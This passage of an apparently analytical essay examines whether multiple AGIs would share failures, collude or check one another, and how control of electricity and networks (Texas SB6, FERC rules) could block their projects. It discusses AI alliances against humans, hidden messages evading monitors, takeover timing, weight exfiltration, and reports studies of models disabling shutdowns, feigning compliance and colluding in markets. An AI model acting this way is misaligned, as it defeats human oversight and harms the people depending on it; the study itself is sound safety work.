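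Chen shows that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. In a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairs predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. The result rests on few failures. Models that are all wrong may also give different wrong answers, although in a yes-or-no vote on a policy they would all give the same one.

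Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared failures, because in a large group some model is likely to guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, there were ten that every model got wrong, compared with none when the options were included.

All of these tests measure what models know and can work out. They provide little evidence about whether AGIs would share bad goals, which could also lead them to agree on a harmful policy. But the similarity in what they know is already a problem, even if their values are good. If A, B and C all overestimate how long hospital generators last without fuel deliveries, they may approve a blackout that kills patients.

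### Making the systems more independent

Buying systems from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that work with images and text and found an error correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found in an experiment that an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement than an auditor from the same family did. Models from different companies can also have a hidden connection. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two.

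Measuring how systems fail would be a better way to choose them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how many of the patterns in one model's texts a compression program could reuse on another's. The pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as many shared failures, beyond the number expected by chance, as the pairs that differed least. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no relationship to shared failures. The relationship between text patterns and shared failures is modest, and nobody has shown that making models write differently would make them fail differently.

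Designers can also look for shared causes of failure and remove them, as Knight and Leveson say hardware engineers do. The AGIs could learn from different data, run on chips from different suppliers and pass safety tests written by different people. They also need separate sources of information. If three very different AGIs all rely on one faulty meter, which shows that the region has 50 gigawatts to spare, they may all approve the 40-gigawatt project.

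People may be the most useful addition, because they learn differently from AGIs and would suffer the blackouts themselves. Suppose five AGIs have a 2% chance of agreeing on a harmful policy because of their shared flaw, and people would independently accept it 30% of the time. Requiring people's consent as well lowers the risk to 0.6%, which adding a hundred more AGIs with the same flaw could not do. But if people rely on the AGIs' analysis, they may accept the policy for the same mistaken reason.

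Greater variety among AGIs raises the risk when any one of them can act alone. In the five-AGI example, removing the shared flaw while keeping each system's total risk at 0.1 would raise the chance of a harmful release from 0.36 to 0.41. A society that makes its AGIs more independent therefore has more reason to keep each of them away from equipment that would let it make a pathogen alone.

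## Whether the AGIs would check one another or side together

Very different AGIs can still collude, meaning that they cooperate secretly or without authorization when their designers meant them to check one another. Suppose three rival developers trained A, B and C on different data, and the three have nothing in common except that each is trying to get more electricity. They can agree in private how to divide it and then vote the same way. Their agreement would be deliberate, unlike the accidental agreement that shared errors cause.

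People who favor having several AGIs usually answer that such systems have no loyalty to each other. If A lies about how much power the region can spare, B gains by exposing the lie, since the electricity might then go to B. Whether B would do this is an old dispute, mostly among people who expect AGIs to become far more intelligent than humans.

### Why rivals might ally against people

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis (2023) accepts that AGIs with different goals would be hostile to each other but still expects them to ally against humans. The post begins with three arguments that AI safety researchers know well but that sound strange to almost everyone else.

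One argument that the AGIs would side together is that very good reasoners come to think alike, because a given problem usually has one best answer. An AGI could then predict another AGI by examining its own thoughts. If it concludes that it should join an alliance, it can infer that the others have concluded the same, and they can form the alliance without communicating. Humans can't take part because they reason differently.

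AGIs might also learn to write down their own values exactly. They could then merge into a joint successor and check that it treats each of them as agreed. Humans couldn't safely join such an agreement unless they could check the successor too. Finally, AGIs might hide messages in ordinary text or code, using choices of wording too subtle for a human to notice. People could assign another AGI to look for these messages, but the messages it finds might include an offer to side with the other AGIs.

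Ruthenis finds all this plausible but unnecessary, and offers a simpler argument about who negotiates with whom. In the analogy, a tribe's land attracts two colonial powers that hate each other, and the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. Before the tribe next meets with that power, the two powers meet many times on other business. The first hints at the tribe's offer to win a concession, the second guesses the rest and makes a better offer, and they divide the land between them. They can reach this deal without any loyalty to each other because they negotiate more often, and understand each other better, than either does with the tribe. Similarly, if A and B can exchange ten thousand proposals between two sittings of parliament, parliament's offer to B may be out of date before B has answered it.

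A weaker party can benefit from a rivalry between stronger ones, but only while the rivalry lasts. In 1701 the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, made peace with France while keeping their ties with England, and for about half a century they bargained with both. Their position collapsed after Britain conquered New France in 1760, because they no longer had a second power to turn to.

A reader replying to Ruthenis objects that the AGIs would not all be equally hostile to people. Those that cared somewhat about humans could form one coalition, with that shared concern as its natural basis. The rest might form another for convenience, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The reader concludes that people need some AGIs that are at least partly on their side, and that setting purely hostile AGIs against each other is a poor substitute.

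### Cheap agreements between machines

The programmer Wei Dai has a different reason to expect AGIs to side together, which is that agreements would be easier for them. In an email titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each hides information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble making managers act in the owners' interest. Two AIs could create a third to act for both, which might make merging much more attractive to them than to companies.

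Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), responds to an argument by Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. The humans would have few skills to sell, but could live well if the robots applied the same laws to humans as to one another. Dai answers that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably not protect people.

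Dai also concludes that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it is a bad merger partner for one that doesn't, because the merged system could not both accept and refuse human control. Such an AI would be left out of mergers and, if merging is a big advantage, would lose ground to less obedient AIs. Dai presents this as a problem for safety research, but it also means that an off switch can hinder collusion, provided every AGI has one.

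A common reply is that coordination is a matter of degree. Today's models can't merge, and people should see AIs gradually get better at working together before they become good enough at it to be dangerous. That would give warning, but companies will also pay for better teamwork, so they may not treat the improvement as a warning.

### Whether incompatible goals mean war

Some people expect AGIs to work against one another rather than form an alliance. Suppose one AGI wants to turn all available matter into computers and another wants to turn it into telescopes. Neither can have everything it wants while the other exists. Every new AGI would be another threat, and so would a new version of an existing one if its developer had changed its goals. An AGI would have a strong reason to expose its rivals, because doing so would remove them and earn human trust.

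An AGI in this position might also have to attack early. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity is 1% this year and grows by half each year, while the number of equally strong AGIs that would then fight for control starts at one and doubles each year. After three years, it has a 3.4% chance of defeating humanity but only a one-in-eight chance of beating the other AGIs afterwards. Its overall chance has fallen from 1% to 0.4%, so it does best to attack at once. People would see a series of clumsy failures and have time to respond. If instead its chance of defeating humanity doubles each year and the number of AGIs grows by half, waiting three years raises its overall chance to 2.4%, and people see nothing until the attack is likely to work.

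The usual argument is that two AGIs with incompatible goals would still have plenty of room for a deal, because a war would destroy some of what both want. Even if they can't divide what they are competing for, they can toss a coin for it, which gives each the same odds as an even fight without the damage. They would have nothing to bargain over only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, which is unlikely if their goals were chosen for different reasons.

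A deal still has to last. If AGI A is growing faster than AGI B, B has to expect A to break an equal split once A is strong enough, so B may prefer to fight now. The argument for peace among AGIs therefore depends on whether they can bind themselves to a deal, for instance by building a joint successor.

It also leaves open whom A would choose as an ally. Suppose A and B each have 40% of all strength and people have 20%. A coalition's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, and the winners divide everything in proportion to the strength each brought, a rule that the sociologist William Gamson proposed for human coalitions in 1961. If A allies with B against people, it has an 80% chance of getting half, which is worth 40%. If A allies with people against B, it has a 60% chance of getting two-thirds, which is also worth 40%. In general, with a for A's strength and x for its ally's,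 A can expect

(a + x) · a / (a + x) = a

The ally's strength doesn't change A's expected gain, because a weaker ally makes victory less likely but also takes a smaller share. In this simple model, A has no reason to prefer another AGI to people.

The choice then depends on factors the model leaves out. A might side with B because a war against B would destroy more than a war against people, or side with people because B would be more dangerous to A afterwards. A also has to reach an agreement with its ally and trust it, and Ruthenis and Dai expect people to be at a disadvantage there.

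### How designers could make collusion difficult

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks fear of collusion has led people to give up too early on using several AIs to check each other. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) set out conditions that make collusion easy or hard, and his *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) repeated them. The last column of the table below applies these conditions to the region where A, B and C vote by simple majority.

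| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many | Three |
| Defectors | Some members are enough | One defector ruins the plan | Any two AGIs can win a vote |
| Similarity | They share histories and goals | They differ, or have opposed goals | Depends on the developers |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information passes through a few limited channels | They negotiate freely |
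| Decisions | They repeat and everyone can see them | They happen once and are hard to observe | Regular public votes |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows all of the above | Nobody has the full picture | The constitution is public |

Drexler would divide a large task among several AI systems, some competing to propose plans and others competing to find faults in them. People choose a plan. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while separate systems monitor budgets and compliance and report to people. Most of these systems would be fixed models that keep no memory from one problem to the next, so an AI that kept a bargain with another could not expect a favour in return later. Drexler argues that companies would want much of this anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics give better answers.

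If a single report can stop a plot, the plot is harder to keep secret when more AGIs are involved, provided they decide independently whether to report it. Suppose each member has an independent 5% chance of doing so. Three AGIs would keep the secret 86% of the time, twenty would keep it 36% of the time, and a hundred would keep it 0.6% of the time. But if the hundred are so alike that either all of them report the plot or none does, they would keep it 95% of the time. Someone also has to believe the report. One AGI could gain by falsely accusing another, so people need a way to tell true accusations from false ones.

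Critics reply that twenty systems cleverer than their designers could see that they would all do better by cooperating, and might find a way to do so that the designers had not thought of. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to assume that intelligence inevitably leads to collusion. A system that never receives a message can't act on it, however clever it is. This argument is convincing for a system that answers one question and stops, but less so for one that runs a port for ten years.

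Much of the dispute comes from picturing different kinds of AGI. Ruthenis and Dai have in mind AGIs with lasting goals that deal with each other constantly. Drexler has in mind tools whose designers decide what each one remembers and what it can contact, and he doubts that anyone needs to build AGIs of the first kind. Salmi's democracy of AGIs is made of that first kind. As the table shows, it meets nearly every condition that makes collusion easy, partly because it is democratic. Public votes let citizens see what the AGIs decide, but they also let one AGI see whether another kept a secret promise. Someone who accepts Drexler's argument should therefore want many narrow systems with restricted contacts, and be wary of three AGIs that negotiate with each other constantly.

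### Many small systems that act as one

Narrow systems pose their own problem because enough of them together may amount to an AGI. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues for this "patchwork AGI hypothesis", in which general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs.

They illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent organises the work, asking a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses trends. Together they produce a report that none of them could have produced alone. Businesses have a financial reason to use such groups, since a large general model is too expensive for most routine jobs and a cheap specialist is good enough. Common standards that let agents find and instruct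 each other also encourage this.

In the region with 100 gigawatts, one agent might forecast electricity prices, another buy long-term supply contracts, a third lease land and a fourth order chips, each doing a legitimate job for a different client. Together they could commit 40 gigawatts to new data centres even though no AGI proposed the project, so a constitution that required AGIs to ask for consent would not stop any of them.

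People might not notice when such a network became an AGI. Tomašev and colleagues think the change might be gradual or come suddenly when somebody adds a better program for assigning tasks. The network could include people who do narrow jobs for it, such as physical work, while the agents set the objectives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects, and for clusters of agents in close, constant contact.

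A count of the AGIs in a region can therefore be too low or too high. There might be three registered AGIs and a fourth that nobody has registered, or ten million agents that together behave like a single AGI. Even so, a patchwork AGI would be a singleton only if its parts came to pursue a common goal and nobody could challenge them, so it still matters whether the parts would collude.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in markets kept apart from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and connected to them through controlled channels. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Trading would automatically slow or stop if activity rose too fast. An agent would also pay a deposit before taking on risky work, and lose it if an independent overseer found wrongdoing. If cheating earns 100 units and the overseer catches one cheat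 in four and takes back the gain, the deposit must exceed 300 units for cheating to lose money on average.

They suggest that such a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because outsiders can observe transactions between agents more easily than thoughts inside one model. They also admit that the network is useful only if it can affect the outside world, and that a capable network might produce more decisions than its human reviewers can check.

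### Groups of agents from one developer

Experiments with current AI agents can't settle what AGIs would do, but they show some habits that designers did not ask for. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), an early and much-cited test of sharing, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource such as a lake of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, then talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tonnes.

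If each of the five agents takes 10 tonnes of fish a month from a lake that holds 100, the remaining 50 tonnes double back to 100, and the fishing can go on forever. If each takes 12, the lake shrinks to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, then is emptied in the third. Most of the 15 models in the study ruined their resource, and even the best kept it going for a full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk to one another helped a great deal, as did prompting them to ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

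Later models are much more capable than these, but more reasoning does not automatically make models more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had models contribute to a common fund, with the option of paying to reward or punish others. Some conventional models cooperated reliably, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated much less.

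Cooperation among agents can also be a risk to people. Agents that can't keep an agreement about fish would probably also be bad at keeping a conspiracy together, and Drexler would restrict the kind of communication that saved the lake. As agents get better at sharing a resource among themselves, people who depend on it have more reason to make sure they are included in the agreement.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) tested a system closer to Drexler's division of work. One agent writes a document, a second compares it with the sources, and a third judges the argument without being able to see the sources. The software enforces these limits, so they hold even if an agent tries to break them. Over 474 writing tasks, the second agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated and sent them back. Finished documents took an average of 4.3 rounds. When a task couldn't be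 done without inventing material, the system first tried to invent it, then declined after five rounds and suggested alternatives.

All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, so the result suggests that a model can catch its own family's mistakes if it has a different job and different information. That is mildly encouraging given the evidence on shared errors, but the evidence is weak. Waites did not run a controlled comparison, and the system wrote the paper about itself under human direction. The 52% figure does not show how many fabrications the checker missed. The writing agent also had nothing to offer the checking agent in return for its silence, so the tasks tested carelessness and invention far more than collusion.

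The most serious case arose outside any planned test of cooperation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. The restrictions on communication, an important condition on Drexler's list, had failed.

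About 500 agents did not join, which suggests that agents from one developer need not all behave alike. But the attack still went ahead. An agent that stays out of a plot does not protect anyone if the others can carry it out without its help. For a check to work, some agents have to report or block the rest, and people have to pay attention to the reports.

### Models that protect other models

An AGI that is supposed to guard another may have to help shut it down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether current models are willing to do this. Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) describes one scenario, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI.

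All eight models in the study sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. They came from six developers, three American and three Chinese. Some put deliberate errors into their answers, changed system settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to comply, or copied the other model's weights elsewhere.

The reasons are unclear. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may imitate a human instinct to protect others, have a general aversion to harming other agents, or have something "resembling AI solidarity". A general aversion to harm might also protect people, but solidarity among AIs would not, and it would make even an otherwise well-behaved model a poor check on other models. A test that makes a model choose between protecting another model and protecting a person would help distinguish these explanations. Models may also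 behave differently in an invented story about a company called OpenBrain than they would in real use.

Neither side in the collusion debate had relied on models protecting one another without being promised anything. Ruthenis expects AGIs to ally because they would gain from it, and Drexler hopes to set things up so that they wouldn't gain. If a model protects another without any promised reward, then rewarding informers may not be enough, and designers would have to change what the models care about or choose guards that don't have this tendency.

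The result covers several developers, but it does not show that models would protect their rivals. Eight people who would each lie to save a relative would not necessarily lie to save one another. The finding still makes it harder to dismiss such behaviour as one company's mistake.

### Models from rival developers in one market

More direct evidence comes from simulated markets. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can drift into collusion even if each behaves well when tested alone. Each agent pursues its assigned goal, such as earning a profit, and collusion results from how the agents adapt to each other. In a companion paper, the same group tests a remedy in a market with two firms and two products.

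The test builds on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), in which each firm decides how much of each product to make. Neither can talk to the other, but both see past prices and quantities. The price of a product is

P = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the total quantity that both firms make. Suppose it costs a firm 40 to make a unit of one product and 50 to make a unit of the other, and its competitor's costs are the other way round. The firms can compete in both markets, or each can leave one to the other. When costs differed in this way, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents divided the market in all ten of the runs they reported. Each firm often ended up making about 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other.

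| What the firms do | Units sold of each product | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete in both markets | 73 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each sells one product and limits supply | 60 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Each makes about 80 units of one and 5 of the other | 85 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

Perfect collusion would raise each firm's profit by a quarter, at the buyers' expense. Lin and colleagues often saw agents learn to keep out of each other's markets, but by the formula, this pattern leaves profits almost unchanged and gives buyers a lower price than competition would. Avoiding each other is still a bad sign in systems that are supposed to check one another, because a firm that has given up a market no longer challenges whoever runs it.

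Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated this kind of test with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two firms used the same model in half of the runs and models from different developers in the other half. The researchers rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms had divided the market compared with ordinary competition. They ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules.

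With no rules against collusion, the average rating was 3.1, and half of the runs were rated severe. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. Under the third set of rules, a simple program monitored quantities and market shares, and a second program imposed penalties that everyone knew in advance. A firm first received a warning, then rising fines, and finally a suspension from the market, but it could earn credits by behaving better. The average rating fell to 1.8, and the number of severe runs fell from 45 to 5.

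Models from competing companies also divided markets in these runs, without communicating. The overall average rating was 3.1, so even if every run with two copies of the same model had received the highest rating of 4, the mixed pairs must have averaged at least 2.1, and a 2 means moderate collusion. The mixed pairs colluded without the shared weights or company loyalty that might explain what OpenAI's agents did together. The models may still have had similar training, and each could work out from its costs which product to concentrate on.

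The penalties may have reduced collusion less than the results suggest, because the study measured collusion by market concentration and specialised production, the same two things the program punished. Agents that wanted to collude could look for a method that affected neither, and more capable agents would be more likely to find one. For example, two firms could split both markets equally and still keep the price high by limiting how much they produce.

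Both the ban and the penalties told the agents not to divide the market, but only the penalties cost them money. To deter a firm that gains 356 units a round from perfect collusion, a fine has to exceed 356 divided by the chance of having to pay it, so at a 50% chance it has to be more than 712. The firms also could not refuse payment or sell during a suspension, because the program controlled the market. Anyone enforcing such rules on A, B and C would need similar control over something those three could not do without.

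## How control of electricity and communication can block a policy

A, B and C all need electricity and network links. If society kept tight control of the power and communication networks, as Salmi suggests, it would have an infrastructure veto over the 40-gigawatt computing project, regardless of the AGIs' votes or promises to one another. The strength of that veto depends on who owns the networks and whether the project can get the same service elsewhere.

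### What the computing project needs

Besides electricity and network links, the project needs chips, water, transport and a way to pay for things. The times in this table are rough.

| Need | Who can withhold it | How soon the loss matters | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid operators, local utilities and, in part, generating companies | Seconds, or whenever backup supplies run out | Batteries, on-site generators, a line to another grid |
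| Network links | Telecom companies and owners of fibre cables | Seconds | Other cables, satellites, radio |
| Chips | Designers, manufacturers and governments that license exports | Months to years, since installed chips keep working | Older chips, other makers, smuggling |
| Water for cooling | Water utilities and holders of water rights | Hours to days | Tanks, wells, air cooling, closed loops |
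| Transport | Ports, railways, hauliers and customs offices | Weeks during construction, much longer afterwards | Other routes, stockpiles |
| Payments | Banks, payment networks and central banks | Days to months, depending on savings | Cash reserves, credit, barter, cryptocurrency |

Chips and transport matter most during construction, so anyone who wants to stop the project by withholding them has to act early. The project needs electricity for as long as it runs, so a utility can still stop it after five years by cutting off the power.

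Water could be a serious constraint too. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Removing 40 gigawatts of heat by evaporation alone would take about 1.4 million tonnes of water a day, roughly what 1.3 million American households use. The project could cool its chips with air instead, but would then need more electricity.

An AGI in a data centre that loses its network links can keep computing, but it can't receive instructions, sell its results, coordinate with other sites or copy itself elsewhere. An operator can also slow a link instead of cutting it. Suppose the AGI's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At a gigabit per second, the AGI could send out a complete copy of itself in a little over two hours. At a megabit per second, this would take about 93 days, but the link could still carry about 20,000 words of text a second. People could therefore keep using the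 AGI's advice while making it much harder for it to leave. It might still send out a smaller program that pursues some of its goals.

### Needed services and replaceable suppliers

A party has a veto if it is the only supplier of a service the project needs, but no single party has one if several could each supply the whole service.

Suppose the project needs all six things in the table, each has a single supplier, and each supplier independently has a 50% chance of agreeing. The probability that the project gets everything it needs is then 0.5⁶, or about 2%. If each service has three suppliers and only one of them has to agree, the probability rises to (1 − 0.5³)⁶, or about 45%. There are now 18 suppliers instead of six, but none can stop the project alone, so the competition that usually keeps prices down also removes each supplier's veto.

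In many cases the project needs several suppliers, though not all of them. If n suppliers can each deliver an amount c and the project needs R, then it needs

k = R/c, rounded up,

of them, and it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop it.

Suppose four companies each own 25 of the region's 100 gigawatts, and A owns one of them. A's project needs 40 gigawatts, so A needs one partner to supply the other 15. The other three companies can block the project only if they all refuse.

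With ten companies of 10 gigawatts each, A still owns one but is 30 gigawatts short. It needs three of the other nine as partners, so blocking the project takes seven refusals. Whether this is safer than having four companies depends on how willing the companies are to sell. The table assumes that each decides independently. Its last two columns add a grid operator whose lines must carry all the power. The operator is as likely to agree as each company.

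| Chance that each party agrees | Four companies | Ten companies | Four companies and a grid operator | Ten companies and a grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 49% | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 88% | 91% | 44% | 46% |

Breaking up the generating companies helps a lot if most of them would refuse to sell, but it doesn't help if half would sell. Their decisions may also be correlated, since an offer of twice the market price would tempt all of them at once.

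The grid operator can stop the project by itself, however many generating companies there are. Generating companies need the operator to enforce a refusal to sell, because power plants on a shared grid feed a common pool and nobody can steer one plant's output to one customer. If A has bought 25 gigawatts and draws 40, the companies that refused to sell will help supply the other 15 until somebody disconnects A or the grid fails.

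If two operators each had a line that could carry all 40 gigawatts the project needs, neither would have a veto. If each line could carry only 25, either operator could block the full project, but neither alone could stop A from building a 25-gigawatt version. A might build a third line over several years, so an operator with a veto this winter may not have one in 2035.

### Noticing, refusing, cutting and holding out

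A formal veto over electricity or communication blocks a policy only if somebody notices that the service is being used for the policy, decides to refuse that use, cuts the service and keeps it cut. If each of these four steps independently has a 90% chance of success, the veto works about 66% of the time.

A grid operator would almost certainly notice a 40-gigawatt load, because it has to match supply and demand from second to second. But a meter records only how much electricity a customer uses, so the operator could not use it to tell medical research from weapons design. A patchwork AGI might also split the project among several hundred ordinary-looking data centres with different owners.

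Refusing to supply electricity takes authority as well as information. An electric utility generally has to serve customers who pay and meet its published terms. An engineer who notices an alarming project usually can't disconnect it for that reason, and a regulator or court that could may take months to do so. The people with that authority may also profit from selling the electricity.

Opening a circuit breaker takes a fraction of a second, but if the project shares a line with a hospital, opening the breaker cuts off both. Operators also send many switching commands over communication links, and an AGI that controlled those links, or the software at either end, could block them. A separate line for the project, with a switch that a technician can open by hand, avoids both problems and is much easier to install before the project connects.

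The operator then has to keep the project disconnected until its fuel runs out. If the project has fuel for five days, but hospitals can manage for only two without software that its AGI runs, the operator will probably reconnect the project before then.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has written some of these steps into law because of data centres and other large users of electricity. During a winter storm in February 2021, millions of households lost power while industrial sites nearby kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that a new state law could prevent a repeat.

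The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) gives new duties to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid serving most of the state. The law's connection standards cover anyone who requests a new or larger connection that would bring the total at a single site above 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission can lower. The customer must disclose whether it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could make it change or drop this one. It must also report any backup generators that can together serve at least half of its own demand but can't export to the grid.

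In an emergency, ERCOT must first use all its available market services, except those that stabilise the grid's frequency. It may then direct the local utility to make a customer with such generators either run them or reduce its demand. A data centre that switches to its generators can therefore keep computing throughout the emergency.

Another clause covers customers that connect at transmission voltage, the high voltage of long-distance lines, after 31 December 2025. Before connecting one, the utility must install any equipment needed "to allow the load to be curtailed during firm load shed". Firm load shed means the blackouts that an operator orders when supply can't meet demand. The utility must consult the customer where feasible but doesn't need the customer's agreement. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt.

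The law also creates a voluntary service in which ERCOT pays customers of at least 75 megawatts to reduce their demand. These customers get at least 24 hours' notice and must stay off until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely restore them.

Similar rules would be an obstacle to the 40-gigawatt project, because it would cause a shortage whenever it ran at full power, and the grid operator could then cut it off. But Senate Bill 6 doesn't allow ERCOT to disconnect a data centre because of what it computes. If the region had 50 gigawatts to spare, an AGI designing a weapon could use 40 of them without triggering the emergency provisions. The threshold also applies to each site separately, so 541 sites of 74 megawatts could use 40 gigawatts in total without any of them reaching it.

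Large users can also connect directly to an existing power plant, which would reduce what the plant supplies to everyone else. The law gives ERCOT up to 120 days to study the effects of such an arrangement and the Commission another 60 to approve it, reject it or set conditions. If the Commission misses its deadline, the law treats the arrangement as approved. The review doesn't apply if the customer's parent company already held a majority interest in the plant on 1 January 2025.

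The Commission has been turning the law into detailed rules. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205* (2026) implements the review of connections to existing power plants. On 12 March 2026 the Commission voted to publish draft connection standards, according to Boldt (2026), and in June it approved a process for studying projects of 75 megawatts or more in batches, as Utility Dive reported. In November its staff proposed a standard contract. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the contract would let ERCOT and the Commission's staff audit a customer's water and energy data, and let ERCOT give part of the customer's transmission capacity to others in some circumstances. Comments were due on 14 December.

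### The Texas pause of 2026

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data centres wanting to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first batch study the same day. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on.

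By then ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) compares this with the state's record demand of 91 gigawatts, set on 22 July. Many of the requested projects will never be built. In September ERCOT conditionally put 204 projects in its top tier and excluded 373 others from the first batch. The top-tier projects total 66.4 gigawatts, almost three-quarters of the record demand.

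Projects that did not meet the audit's disclosure requirements would not get a connection. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order might not apply to projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region or to projects that relied entirely on their own generators.

On 21 September Abbott also asked the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. This second pause worked badly. *The data center pause is officially over*, a post on the blog Off the Kuff, quotes a Houston Chronicle review of 14 projects, which found that construction had continued on at least six. Some developers used other permits that were still valid, and others built without any active permit. The developers said they had complied, and some said the agency had allowed them to continue.

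Abbott lost re-election in November. Ten days later his staff told the environmental agency to resume issuing permits, although the audit was unfinished. The pause on grid approvals seems to have lasted longer, since National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported a 95% response rate in early December. ERCOT had asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but the developers of only six had indicated that they were open to it. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the Commission a week later. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centres.

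A state can put an entire industry's grid connections on hold within a day and keep them on hold for months. Refusing a new connection is easier than cutting off an existing customer, because nobody loses a service they already rely on. The building sites suggest that a legal ban is weaker than control over grid connections, because a developer can start building without a permit but can't draw grid power until somebody connects the site.

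The episode is weak evidence about restraining an AGI. The developers were companies that could lose money and had reputations to protect before the legislature met. None of them tried to seize a substation or rewrite ERCOT's software. The decision also lay largely with the governor, so an AGI that wanted the pause to end would have had to persuade only one person.

### Federal rules on large users

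In most of the rest of the United States, the federal government and the states share authority over the grid. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, which don't include ERCOT, to justify or change their rules for large users. FERC asked for faster studies, protection for other customers from the costs, rules for users with their own power plants, and new services for users who can reduce their demand. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out that the orders don't themselves change any operator's terms.

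PJM, the largest of the six operators, serves 13 states and Washington, D.C. It expects a shortage from 2027, and had proposed letting new large users connect without bringing matching new supply if they agreed to cut their demand ahead of a grid emergency. FERC rejected that plan on 9 October (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*, FERC found that the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large users. But it approved a registry that records the location, power supply and expected growth of every user of 50 megawatts or more.

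PJM may therefore notice a large user, but it isn't allowed to decide on its own to cut that user off before everyone else. According to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, the states decide who loses power first. One FERC commissioner, David Rosner, thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but he too leaves the rule to state regulators. If the region with 100 gigawatts spanned several states, A could build in the state with the weakest rule and draw on the same pool of electricity as the others.

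The regional operators have answered FERC's June orders with proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes new PJM services for users who want to connect sooner and will accept limits in return. These users would have to show that they can reduce their demand within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one failure and end it after a second. The operator in New York would combine sites that are electrically close and within two miles of each other when deciding whether a user reaches its 50-megawatt threshold. That would make it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing one project among neighbouring buildings, though not among distant ones. FERC had not approved any of these proposals at the start of December.

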